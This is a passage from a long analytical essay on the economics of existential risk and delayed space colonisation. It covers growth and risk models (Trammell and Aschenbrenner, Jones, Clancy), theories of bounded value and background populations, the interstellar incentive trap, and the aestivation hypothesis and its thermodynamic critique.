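The weakest part of the model is k, since nobody has measured how fast preparation makes a dangerous step safer. The model also assumes that preparation continues at full speed while the dangerous technology waits, but if all of science slows down, so does safety research. If k is only 1 per cent, the best wait is ten years, which adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of survival (second row of the table).

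### Does growth bring safety with it?

In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider what happens when all technology speeds up together. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

Their first argument is that faster progress reduces the time spent at each dangerous stage. In the 2024 version's simplest model, the yearly hazard depends only on the level of technology, and humanity passes through the same levels in the same order at any speed. The total risk at each stage is roughly the yearly hazard multiplied by the number of years spent there. If the hazard is 0.2 per cent a year, a stage that lasts 50 years carries about a 9.5 per cent chance of catastrophe, while one that lasts 25 years carries about 4.9 per cent. People living through the faster version might see the hazard rise more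 quickly and think that progress was making the world less safe, but they would face less risk in total.

Stopping altogether is the worst choice in this model because the hazard never goes away, so a catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than it is now, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

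This argument works only if the hazard falls towards zero at higher levels of technology, and falls fast enough. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain at any speed. The second argument gives a reason to expect such a fall, because richer people pay more for safety. Someone who already takes several holidays a year gains less from another one and has more to lose by dying. A government that balances consumption against safety will therefore give up a growing share of consumption as the country grows richer. Pollution follows a similar pattern, often rising early in industrialisation and falling once people can afford to clean it up. Economists call this a Kuznets curve, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner call their version an "existential risk Kuznets curve".

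The curve can appear even if every new technology is dangerous in itself and the government cares little about the distant future. But safety spending must be effective enough that a society could reduce the hazard by putting all the gains from growth into safety, and the benefit of extra consumption must fade quickly as consumption grows. Economists measure how quickly it fades with a number, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and when γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before. In the model, humanity has some chance of lasting survival only if γ is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which they take as a central estimate from macroeconomics.

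They also run a simulation that starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They set the hazard at about 0.1 per cent a year today, rising for another 25 years before it falls. That gives humanity about a 65 per cent chance of surviving from now on. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, a proportional gain of 1.1 per cent. If the future is a billion years on a plateau, reaching it ten years sooner adds only one part in 100 million to its value, so on these figures faster progress is valuable almost entirely because it reduces the danger. But a policy that cut the hazard by 45 per cent for the next 20 years would reduce the total risk just as much, and may be easier to achieve than ten extra years of progress in everything.

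The theory has changed a good deal since Aschenbrenner's 2020 version. In that model, the danger depended on the size of the economy, and society divided its researchers and workers between consumption and safety. If risk rose too fast with scale, nothing could prevent a catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that the newer model replaces safety goods with a single policy choice. The 2024 version also begins with the argument about time, which needs no economics, and adds a treatment of step risk. The 2025 version directly addresses which rate of growth is safest. David Thorstad, who doubts the danger will pass, criticised an earlier draft of the model, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the 2024 model withstands his criticism.

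Other objections concern the government in the model. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of the 2020 paper, argues that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and that growing richer does not reduce this fear. The model has one planner and no rivals, so this is a serious problem for the second argument. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reverse their result, but they think the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting.

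*Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* raises another doubt, that growth might be a mistake if risk peaks high enough. A high peak alone doesn't show this, because a slower society has to cross the same peak and spends longer on it. Slowing down helps only if the society uses the time to lower the peak or never crosses it. The same discussion makes the better point that people worried about existential risk mostly want to spend a larger share of resources on safety, which need not slow growth.

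The most important limitation is that protective measures have to speed up along with dangerous technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective policies and tools improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology accelerates. If technology grows slowly enough, the total risk stays finite and humanity may survive, but if it grows faster, protection never catches up and a catastrophe becomes certain.

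Speeding up AI alone is a balanced acceleration only if AI speeds up protection as much as danger, and the paper does not show that it would. Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration*, a newsletter article about the paper, overlooks this condition when it concludes that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all.

### What if haste makes each step more dangerous?

The argument about time does not apply to step risk, because a faster pace does not reduce the number of dangerous experiments.

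Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that yearly step risk is proportional to the pace of development raised to a power ζ. Doubling the pace multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ but halves the number of years needed for the same progress, so it multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, speed doesn't change the total. If ζ is 2, doubling the pace doubles the total, perhaps because regulators can't keep up or because new technologies interact in ways nobody has had time to study. If ζ is below 1, going faster reduces even step risk.

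The 2025 version keeps this condition. Faster growth raises step risk if the hazard rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation (quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026, a business commentary). In that case, the safest pace may be moderate, but it is still above zero as long as there is any state risk.

Suppose, for example, that getting through the next stage of technology at today's pace carries a 1 per cent state risk and a 4 per cent step risk, and that ζ is 2. At half the pace, the state risk doubles to 2 per cent and the step risk halves to 2 per cent, so the total falls from 5 per cent to 4 per cent. At a quarter of the pace, the state risk is 4 per cent and the step risk is 1 per cent, so the total returns to 5 per cent. Slowing down lowers the total risk in this case, but only up to a point. 2PM's conclusion that slower progress is safer only under extremely narrow conditions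 is much stronger than this result supports.

Good policy may make speed safer. In the 2024 version, a society that already pays for safety responds to faster development by paying more. Faster growth then reduces step risk as long as ζ is below

1 + β / (γ − 1)

where β measures how strongly the risk responds to safety policy. With β at 2 and γ at 1.5, the threshold is 5 instead of 1. This depends on safety measures that cover many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects against every laboratory in the area, however many are at work, but each laboratory also needs its own safety equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their formula exaggerates the advantage of doing experiments together, so the higher threshold shows what is possible and should not count as an estimate.

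### Are the gains worth the danger?

Other economists have asked how much risk people should accept in return for growth. In *The AI Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2024) asks when society should continue with AI, given that it may bring both rapid growth and human extinction. According to Markus Academy's (2023) notes on one of Jones's lectures, a planner in his simple model chooses how many years to use AI. Each year of use raises consumption and adds to the probability of extinction. The planner maximises the chance of survival multiplied by the well-being that consumption brings.

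Suppose each year of using a technology raises consumption by 10 per cent at a 1 per cent risk of extinction, and people today value a year of life at six times a year's consumption. This multiple rises as consumption grows. A planner should stop using the technology when the multiple reaches ten, because the expected loss from a 1 per cent risk of extinction then equals the gain from the extra consumption.

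If γ is 1, the planner stops using AI after 40 years, by which time consumption has risen about 55-fold and humanity has run a 33 per cent risk of extinction. If γ is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and an extinction risk of about 4 per cent. If the risk is 2 per cent a year, the planner should not use AI at all for either value of γ.

γ matters so much because it determines how much great wealth can improve life. When γ is 2, even unlimited consumption would make life only one sixth better than now, so it could not justify more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction. Faster, Please! reports that Jones's work makes an exception for AI that helps people live longer, since longer lives directly offset some of the loss from extinction.

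In Jones's model, the planner either runs the risk or gives up the extra growth for good. Bostrom assumes instead that a delay only postpones the gains, so a much smaller risk is enough to justify waiting. Trammell and Aschenbrenner object that static models like Jones's make stopping look too attractive, because stopping is perfectly safe in them. If the world already faces a state risk, a planner who stops does not escape extinction.

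In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Matt Clancy (2024), a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, makes a similar calculation for science as a whole. He estimates that a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. He weighs this against the danger that advances in biology will let more people design deadly viruses. If these viruses could not end civilisation, faster science would still be worthwhile unless they killed more than about 0.15 per cent of the population each year.

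Clancy takes his forecasts from a tournament in which 170 people debated existential risks. Half were experts in the relevant subjects and half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median superforecaster gave a 4 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median expert gave 10.25 per cent. Both groups' forecasts imply yearly deaths well below 0.15 per cent, so the case for science still holds if only ordinary deaths are counted.

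For extinction, however, Clancy calculates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly risk 140 times higher than the superforecasters' do. In one version of the model, the experts' figures imply that science should not go faster if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. If this threshold is inversely proportional to the risk, it would be about 14,000 years on the superforecasters' figures.

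Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. But for anyone who expects a future of a billion good years, the choice between the two groups hardly matters, because that future is worth far more than either threshold. The answer then depends on whether faster science adds years of danger or only brings them forward. Clancy also considers the possibility that science will eventually end the dangerous period, in which case faster science could shorten it.

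### Can we speed up only the protective technologies?

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. In a hypothetical case Clancy describes, better-run science lets terrorists engineer viruses ten years sooner, but the defences come from AI companies whose schedule doesn't change, so the attackers have ten more years before the defences arrive. Spending the same money on vaccines or disease monitoring would avoid this problem. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging research that helps people engineer pathogens may reduce the risk more than any change in the general pace of progress.

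The mathematician John von Neumann, whom Clancy quotes, doubted in 1955 that anyone could steer technology so finely. He argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". Governments had tried to separate secret military science from open science, and he thought such a separation lasted perhaps five years.

Clancy replies that a few years could still be very valuable if the technologies that transform our prospects arrive soon. The timing model supports his point. If the step risk starts at 10 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year as preparation continues, delaying a dangerous step by five years would raise the chance of survival from 90 to nearly 92 per cent, even after counting the extra state risk during the wait.

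A harder problem is that work on a safer technology may produce a dangerous one. Bostrom discusses brain emulation, or copying a human brain in a computer. An emulation might be safer than an AI designed from scratch because it would inherit human values. But emulation research could teach engineers enough about the brain to build AI that uses the brain's methods without having human values, and this AI might arrive first. Bostrom concludes that emulation would probably make the first transition less risky, but that a second transition, to AI, might follow, and he is unsure whether the total risk would fall.

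It is also hard to know when a technology has already delivered most of its benefits. Bostrom thought that computers were fast enough for most of the uses that help people communicate and deliberate, so faster hardware would mainly bring dangerous AI closer. Kenzi Amodei objected that people in the 1800s could have said the same about machines, and would have been wrong. Choosing which technologies to speed up is easier when they are close to a specific use. A sensor that detects new viruses in sewage is clearly protective, while a general advance in reading and writing DNA helps both the people who make vaccines and the people who make weapons.

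## Does value keep growing with the amount of resources used?

In most of the calculations so far, two galaxies full of flourishing people count for exactly twice as much as one. But the second galaxy might add less value than the first, and beyond some point further galaxies might add almost nothing. If so, the total value of the future is lower. Delay also does less harm, because the galaxies that humanity loses by waiting are the ones that would have added the least value.

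### Three ways to value a galaxy

Let R be the resources a civilisation uses, measured in star systems, and let the first system have a value of 1. Value (V) might grow in proportion to R, with diminishing returns, or only up to a ceiling. The table includes a milder and a stronger version of diminishing returns. It assumes 10²² stars within reach, the middle of Ord's range. The last column counts only the loss of galaxies that recede out of range, at one part in 5 billion a year.

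| How value grows | Formula | Value of 10²² systems | Share of value lost with half the galaxies | Longest delay worth a 1% proportional gain in survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | V = R | 10²² | 50% | 50 million years |
| Diminishing, mild | V = √R | 10¹¹ | 29% | 100 million years |
| Diminishing, strong | V = log₂(1 + R) | 73 | 1.4% | 2.5 billion years |
| Up to a ceiling | V = 2R / (1 + R) | just under 2 | 1 part in 10²² | no limit |

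Extinction loses 100 per cent of the value in every row. Losing everything is therefore twice as bad as losing half the galaxies if value is proportional to resources, but 73 times as bad if value follows the logarithmic formula. With the ceiling, the first star system provides half of the maximum possible value. The Milky Way will never recede from us, so no delay could put the rest out of reach.

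The very long delays in the table need a qualification, because value can have diminishing returns in resources without having them in time. If each year's value counts separately, missing one year in a billion still loses about a billionth of the future's value. In Ord's example of steady expansion through space, a year's delay loses four billionths if value is proportional to volume, 2.5 billionths on the square-root formula, and about one billionth with a ceiling on each year's value. A 1 per cent gain in survival would then justify waiting 2.5 million, 4 million and 10 million years respectively, so diminishing returns still strengthen the case for safety, but much less than in the table.

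The less the whole future is worth, the weaker the case for spending money on safety instead of malaria bednets.

A low enough ceiling on the future's value can even weaken the case for putting safety before speed. Suppose each year of delay in medicine and economic growth deprives people alive now of a tenth of the well-being the world currently enjoys in a year. This loss is negligible if the future is worth a billion years like the present one. But if the future's value levels off at 1,000 such years, the loss is one part in 10,000, and a 1 per cent gain in the chance of survival justifies only a century of delay.

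### Is one proportional part enough?

Bostrom needs only one significant component of the good to keep adding up, even if others, such as diversity, level off.

To test this, give the proportional component a weight w and the component with a ceiling the remaining weight:

V = (1 − w) × 2R / (1 + R) + w × R

With 10²² star systems, the first term stays below 2 and the second is w × 10²², so the proportional component supplies most of the value whenever w is above about 2 parts in 10²². By this test, Bostrom's requirement that the component be significant is much stronger than necessary.

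The formula treats the two components as equally valuable at the scale of one star system, but we could instead compare them at the scale of the whole affectable universe. A weight of 1 per cent would then mean 1 per cent of the value of the best possible future. A single star system would provide nearly half of all attainable value, and losing half the galaxies would reduce that value by only about 0.5 per cent. So two people could agree that 1 per cent of what they care about grows without limit, and still disagree by more than 20 orders of magnitude about how much distant galaxies matter compared with everything else.

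Bostrom's claim about the size of the waste depends on this choice of scale, but his ranking of safety above speed does not, provided the future is worth far more than the present generation's stake in it. Both components of value favour safety. If the component proportional to resources has a weight of 10 per cent on the second scale, a 1 per cent gain in the chance of survival is worth a delay of about 500 million years, which would lose a tenth of the galaxies.

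Scale also causes a problem when someone is unsure which theory of value is right. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) consider a rule that sets the difference in value between extinction and the best future we could achieve to be the same under every theory. They object that, absurdly, a theory on which scale matters would lose influence when more turned out to be at stake. For example, astronomers in the 1920s began to realise that the affectable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under the rule, this discovery should have cut the weight of unbounded theories a billionfold in decisions about things of a known size, such as saving a village.

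Other rules give different results. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious plan, which will probably produce a modest utopia, with a gamble that has a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future, 20 per cent of extinction and 10 per cent of dystopia. One rule makes the gamble far worse than extinction, another makes the two plans almost equal, and a third strongly favours the gamble. They lean towards rules that give unbounded theories more influence, but without much confidence.

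### When averages behave like totals

Some theories put a ceiling on value because of how they treat population. Average utilitarianism, for example, ranks worlds by the average well-being of everyone who ever lives, so creating more people at that average level adds no value.

Yet Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that such theories can care about numbers after all. Their argument relies on a background population, meaning everyone who will have existed whatever we do, including past animals and any distant aliens. Suppose this population has Z members with average well-being b. Adding n people with average well-being a changes the overall average by

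n × (a − b) / (n + Z)

If Z is much larger than n, the denominator is almost constant, so the change is nearly proportional to n. Average utilitarianism then in effect ranks outcomes by adding up the amount by which each life exceeds b.

When b is zero, the expression has the same form as the ceiling formula in the table. New lives provide half their maximum value when they are as numerous as the background population. Value therefore keeps growing for longer when the background population is larger.

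Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for theories on which each extra life counts for less as the population grows, and for several theories that penalise inequality. The background population's average well-being must stay fixed as its size grows, and for the theories that penalise inequality, so must its whole distribution of well-being. How large the background population must be depends on the options being compared. One exception is a theory that ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each person a fixed fraction of the weight of the person just below. Tarsney and Thomas consider it crazy that, in a large world, this theory can count adding excellent lives as harmful merely because enough slightly better lives already exist.

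In an earlier draft, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) estimate the size of the real background population by assuming that 100 billion mammals have been alive at any time since the extinction of the dinosaurs, each living for about ten years. That makes 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals. If mammals count for less because of their short lives and small brains, the total is equivalent to about 2 × 10¹³ humans. Counting all vertebrates over 500 million years, without this reduction, gives 5 × 10²⁰.

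The draft then compares making ten billion people alive today 50% better off with securing a future of 10¹⁷ people who are twice as well off as people are now. The background population has an average well-being of zero.

| Background population | Value of securing the future, as a multiple of the value of helping people now |
|---|---|
| None | about 2 |
| 10¹³ | about 4,000 |
| 10²⁰ | about 40 million |
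| A theory that simply adds up lives | 40 million |

Past animals are therefore enough to make an average utilitarian care a great deal about human survival, but not enough to make value grow in proportion to the number of galaxies we settle. If the future could hold 10³⁰ lives, losing half of them would reduce its value by only about one part in 2 billion, even with 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates in the background population. For value to be proportional on that scale, the background population must be larger than the future one, which would require many other civilisations. Tarsney and Thomas think it plausible that the background population is orders of magnitude larger than the population of the region we can affect. That may be true, since the universe probably extends far beyond what we can see, but nobody has yet found life beyond Earth.

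If such civilisations live much better lives than our descendants would, human survival lowers average wellbeing, and by that standard a larger human future makes the world worse.

An average utilitarian might reply that we should consider only the people our actions could affect. Tarsney and Thomas answer that this sets people with identical values against each other. Suppose Ann must create either a person with a neutral life who dies before Bob acts, or a slightly miserable person who lives on into Bob's time. Bob then creates either three people at welfare level 5 or one at level 6. If Ann creates the neutral life, Bob has nobody else to average in, so he creates the one person at level 6. Ann would rather he created three, so she creates the miserable person to change his calculation. Both would have preferred the neutral life followed by the three good ones.

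These results concern outcomes that are certain. Tarsney and Thomas leave open how such theories should treat risks, so they do not settle how much delay an average utilitarian should accept for a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of survival.

### How hard is a near-best future to reach?

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that humanity could come close to the best possible future simply by surviving and treating people decently, as it might if value has a low ceiling. They call a future near-best if it has at least 90 per cent of the value of the best future humanity could realistically achieve, and mostly great if it has at least half. They measure value by gambles, so a mostly great future must be at least as good as a 50-50 gamble between that best future and extinction. They call a theory of value easygoing if many likely futures would be mostly great, and fussy if very few would.

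They test theories on a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and very happy people in our solar system. If value is proportional to resources, this utopia is worth almost nothing beside the best future, since even an ideal civilisation filling the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion. Such a theory would prefer a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guarantee of the utopia. Using every galaxy would not be enough either, because the best uses of matter and energy probably produce far more value than typical ones. (A future worth a tiny fraction of the best need not be bleak, as the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out. It could be our own world with the harm and pain removed.)

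Capping the value of the entire universe changes little if the universe is vast and has a large background population. Humanity can then change the total value only slightly, and any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, so the value humanity adds still grows roughly in proportion to the resources it uses.

The ceiling on value has to apply to the difference humanity makes, and much then depends on how good and bad things combine. Suppose we total the good and the bad separately, limit each total, and assume that a utopia around one star reaches half of the upper limit. Misery filling one star system would then reach half of the lower limit. A civilisation spread over 10²² stars would therefore not be mostly great if it contained just one star system's worth of misery.

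On such a theory, expansion becomes dangerous if misery has no limit. Suppose the good in a civilisation follows the ceiling formula, while one part in a million of its resources produces misery that keeps adding up. The best size is then about 1,400 star systems, and beyond about 2 million the civilisation is worse than extinction. Someone who holds this theory has no reason to hurry towards distant galaxies and a strong reason to stay away until the misery is under control.

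The alternative is to subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling. This makes near-best futures easy to reach, but Moorhouse and MacAskill object that it makes value change too suddenly. A million galaxies of happiness and a million of misery would cancel out, and adding one more happy solar system would take the future from worthless to mostly great.

They conclude that most plausible theories are fussy. Their case is convincing for proportional theories. For theories with a ceiling, it depends on the view that totalling goods and bads separately is more natural, but it seems at least as strange that misery around a single star could spoil half the value of 10²² others. A narrow target may also still be likely to be hit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because people set out to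 build them.

### Is our universe too small to matter?

In 2014, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked whether someone who wants ever more resources should care much about a universe as limited as ours. Our universe seems able to support only a finite amount of computation (Dai used a figure of about 10¹²⁰ operations), but we could have found ourselves in one that supports vastly more.

Dai's question builds on the moral parliament, which Newberry and Ord (2021) set out formally in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Someone unsure about ethics imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain over what to do.

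Suppose a proportional theory and a theory with a low ceiling have equal numbers of delegates, who do not yet know whether the universe contains 10²² usable stars or 10⁴⁰. For the proportional theory, nearly all the value at stake is in the larger universe, so its delegates would give up all their influence in the smaller one to raise their share in the larger from 50 to 60 per cent. The low-ceiling theory gives both universes equal weight, so its delegates would accept the trade, gaining 50 points of influence in one and losing only 10 in the other. If we then find ourselves in the smaller universe, the proportional theory's delegates have already traded away their votes, and astronomical waste should hardly influence us.

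Nobody made this deal, so it binds us only if we should keep agreements that we would have made before learning where we are. That principle is controversial in decision theory. A milder adjustment doesn't require it. A donor who learns that the future is smaller than expected may move money to present needs because spending on the future would do less good than they had thought. Dai's later essay *Beyond Astronomical Waste* accepts that a total utilitarian may reject the argument, and looks instead for sources of value larger than anything our own universe offers.

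### Why modest and unlimited aims can coexist

The same difference in values makes real bargains possible. Suppose two parties each have an even chance of winning a contest for all 10²² star systems. If both value resources in proportion to their quantity, each is indifferent between half the systems for certain and a 50 per cent chance of all of them. They gain from dividing the systems only because they avoid the damage a contest would do and the resources it would use up.

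If one party's values follow the ceiling formula, its even chance of winning the contest is worth half of everything it could want, but 100 star systems would give it 99 per cent. If it offers the other party nearly all the rest, both do almost twice as well as they would expect to do from the contest. A person divided between the two kinds of value can make a similar compromise. Reserving the whole Milky Way for aims that a single galaxy can satisfy would take only one part in 20 billion from the proportional aims.

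The bargain works only if the modest party doesn't mind what happens elsewhere. If it wants no one anywhere to suffer, 100 star systems will not satisfy it while the other party is free to fill the rest with suffering. The other party could even try to extract concessions by threatening to cause suffering, and *Convergence and Compromise* warns that such threats could cancel or reverse the gains from trade.

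## Would it be better to settle early but use the resources later?

A civilisation could send its ships early, secure distant stars with a few machines, and keep most of the matter in reserve for billions of years. "Delayed colonisation" can therefore mean that ships leave later, that settlers secure a region's resources later, or that they use those resources later. Bostrom treats these as a single delay in his estimate.

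Leaving a year later puts about one 5-billionth of the reachable galaxies out of reach. If we secure a galaxy later, its stars burn fuel in the meantime, and somebody else may take it first. But once we have secured it, waiting to use its resources may lose nothing, and might even multiply what we can do with them.

Settlers would reach different galaxies at very different times in any case. Ord calculates that travellers at light speed would need 30 billion years to reach half of the galaxies within range and 100 billion years to reach 99 per cent of them.

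### When should the ships leave?

Leaving early makes little sense if a faster ship, launched later, will get there first. In a 1944 short story by A. E. van Vogt, travellers spend 500 years on their way to Alpha Centauri and find that people who left after them already live there. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called this the incentive trap. Kennedy (2013) later explained that voyagers are stuck with the technology they took with them. If progress at home continues, each generation therefore has a reason to leave the journey to the next.

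Kennedy's "wait calculation" shows that the reason eventually runs out. Suppose the speed of spacecraft grows by a fraction g each year. A journey that would take τ years if it began today would take about g × τ years less if it began next year. Waiting brings the arrival forward only while that saving is more than a year, so the best time to leave is when the journey has shortened to

τ = 1 / g

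Later ships will overtake anyone who leaves before then, and nobody who leaves afterwards will arrive as soon.

Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy's result that, with growth of 1.4 per cent a year, the best plan for reaching a star six light years away is to leave in about 635 years and travel for 145, a total of 780 years. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (Heller, 2017) gives Kennedy's total as 712 years. The formula for travel time accounts for most of the difference. If speed grows by 1.4 per cent a year, the journey should take 72 years, whereas 145 years fits a speed that doubles once a century.

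Heller thinks speeds have grown much faster than either rate. A steam locomotive of 1804 moved at about one metre per second, and in 2015 the Voyager 1 probe was leaving the solar system at 17,000 metres per second. Speed therefore doubled 14 times in 211 years, growing by 4.7 per cent a year. If that growth continued and the best available ship would take 100 years to reach a star, travellers would arrive soonest by waiting 33 years and then flying for 22. Once the journey takes less than about 22 years, waiting delays their arrival.

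Since no ship can go faster than light, Heller also models growth in the energy given to the probe rather than in its speed. In that model, once probes can travel to Alpha Centauri at 19.6 per cent of light speed, waiting for faster ones no longer leads to an earlier arrival. Breakthrough Starshot, a project to push tiny probes with lasers, aims for 20 per cent.

These growth rates are hard to trust. Heller does not claim that the trend will continue, and no probe launched since Voyager 1 in 1977 has left the solar system faster. According to the website Centauri Dreams, Kennedy thought that a single breakthrough was unlikely to change the overall rate much, because growth combines progress in many fields.

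Kennedy also thought it quite probable that civilisation had already passed the danger of collapse. If Ord's one-in-six risk for this century also applied to later centuries, humanity would have only about a 31 per cent chance of getting through a 635-year wait. That would be a reason to leave sooner than the formula suggests, at least if the settlers would be safer than the people at home.

The wait calculation gives the earliest arrival at one star. For someone who wants to reach as many galaxies as possible, speed matters because it extends the range. The volume within reach grows with the cube of speed, so a speed gain of one part in 15 billion adds one part in 5 billion to the volume, which makes up for a year's wait. (Ord asks for a speed gain of one part in 5 billion, three times as much as necessary.) At half the speed of light, one part in 15 billion is a centimetre per second. If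 speeds kept growing at Heller's historical rate, they would increase by that much in about a twentieth of a second.

Speed cannot keep growing like this. By going faster, a civilisation that already travelled at 99 per cent of light speed could add at most 3 per cent to the volume it reached, which would make up for a delay of about 150 million years. If Armstrong and Sandberg are right that the energy from a few hours of sunlight could launch probes to every galaxy in range, a civilisation could send slow probes now and faster ones later instead of waiting, and would lose very little if the first batch proved useless.

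### Saving energy for a colder universe

In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) suggest that an advanced civilisation would secure a large region early and then lie dormant until the universe was much colder. They call this aestivation, the word for an animal's sleep through a hot summer. They proposed it to explain why we see no aliens, but the same reasoning would apply to our descendants.

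By Landauer's limit, erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures. Even a reversible computer has to erase some bits, because it makes errors that need correcting. It gives off the resulting heat to the coldest surroundings available, which will eventually be the background radiation of the universe.

That radiation cools as space expands, and its temperature will halve about every 12 billion years. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that in 1.4 trillion years it will reach 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin and stop falling, because the accelerating expansion itself produces a faint radiation at that temperature. The ratio of the present temperature to the final one gives their multiplier:

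2.7 K ÷ (2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K) ≈ 10³⁰

A joule saved until then could erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as a joule used today. At that rate, the mass of the Earth, converted to energy, would support more computation than the mass of the observable universe would now.

The full multiplier is hardly practical because, close to the minimum temperature, a civilisation the size of a supercluster would have to wait 100 quadrillion years after each erasure for the heat to escape. Sandberg and colleagues consider 10⁻⁸ kelvin more realistic, because below that temperature errors come mainly from quantum effects, which further cooling does not reduce. The background will cool to that temperature in about 270 billion years. The table shows how many bits a civilisation could erase with the energy in a supercluster's ordinary matter, about 1.8 × 10⁶² joules by their figures.

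| Working temperature | Bits erased in total | Compared with using the energy now |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 K, today's background | 7 × 10⁸⁴ | 1 |
| 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K, finishing within 10³³ years | 2.5 × 10⁹⁰ | 350,000 times |
| 10⁻⁸ K, the more realistic case | 2 × 10⁹³ | 270 million times |
| About 10⁻³⁰ K | 10¹¹⁵ | about 10³⁰ times |

(For 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ kelvin they print 10⁸⁰, but their own power and temperature give 10⁹⁰.)

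Even if waiting multiplied the computation a civilisation could get from its energy by only 270 million, it would gain more by waiting than by expanding. Everything it could reach at 99 per cent of light speed has an estimated mass of about 70,000 superclusters. A civilisation that stayed in its own supercluster and waited could therefore compute thousands of times more than one that settled the whole region and used the energy at once.

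The dormant civilisation would leave automated systems to stop its own members from starting early and to prevent newcomers from reducing the territory's value, for instance by launching self-replicating probes. Individual machines would eventually fail, but a system that slowly added backup copies would have some chance of lasting indefinitely. Sandberg and colleagues assume that the civilisation has largely solved its coordination problems and can defend what it holds. They also warn that a colonisation plan may be impossible to renegotiate once the ships have left, so it may be wise to allow for more than one theory of what is valuable.

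Waiting this long makes sense only for an extraordinarily safe civilisation. In the long run the cosmic background cools by about one part in 17 billion a year, so saving energy for another year is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of losing it is smaller than that. Discounting the future by even one part in a billion a year would also cancel the gain. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a civilisation could switch itself off and count only the time it experienced, so a trillion years would seem to pass in an instant. This would avoid the problem of discounting, but a sleeping civilisation could still lose its reserves. They accept that aestivation is rational only after a civilisation has dealt with urgent threats to its survival, and add that the size of the potential gain makes reducing those threats early even more important.

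### Does the civilisation need to sleep?

*Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) argues that the hypothesis rests on a mistake about thermodynamics. When a computer erases a bit, it needs somewhere to put the disorder, or entropy, that it removes from its memory. Any system that is less disordered than its energy allows has room for more. Physicists call this room negentropy, and one bit of it can erase one bit of error at any temperature.

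Landauer's limit is expressed in joules because it assumes that the disorder goes into something already as disordered as its energy allows, such as the background radiation. Adding disorder there requires adding heat, and the colder the radiation, the less heat it takes. Bennett and colleagues point out that Sandberg and colleagues' argument requires a store that can supply vast amounts of energy but absorb almost no disorder, so that all the disorder has to go into the background radiation.

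With real matter, a civilisation can erase as many bits now as it could later. Suppose it owns a hot rock and a cold rock. Heat flowing between them can drive an engine that erases the computer's memory and moves the memory's disorder into the cold rock, until the rocks reach the same temperature. The number of bits erased depends only on the rocks, so an ideal engine would erase as many today as in a trillion years. The present universe is full of such temperature differences, and a civilisation can use them now without what Overcoming Bias' *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* calls a "penalty for early withdrawal".

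Part of the hypothesis survives. Once a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every difference within it, only the difference between that matter and the sky remains. At that stage it does pay to wait. If the matter is at temperature M and the sky at temperature S, the number of bits it can erase is proportional to

M/S − 1 − ln(M/S)

This comes to 6.7 when the matter is ten times as hot as the sky and 992 when it is a thousand times as hot, so waiting for the sky to become a hundred times colder multiplies the computation by nearly 150. A civilisation that used each small temperature difference as it appeared would gain almost nothing from the cooling, because halving the size of each step doubles the number of steps but quarters the computation each one yields.

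Even then, the civilisation could postpone the wait by trapping some of the background radiation in a container and using it as another cold rock. It would need matter for the walls, which gives it a further reason to control as much matter as possible, including matter with no other use. Bennett and colleagues' argument weakens the case for using resources late, but it adds a reason to secure them early.

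Sandberg confirmed that Bennett and colleagues had summarised the hypothesis fairly. He and his co-authors also helped the critics by email, but did not endorse the critics' model for testing it. They do not seem to have published a reply. In 2021, Ord mentioned the criticism without settling the dispute. He treats the gain from waiting as an upper bound because hardware may never work reliably at such low temperatures.

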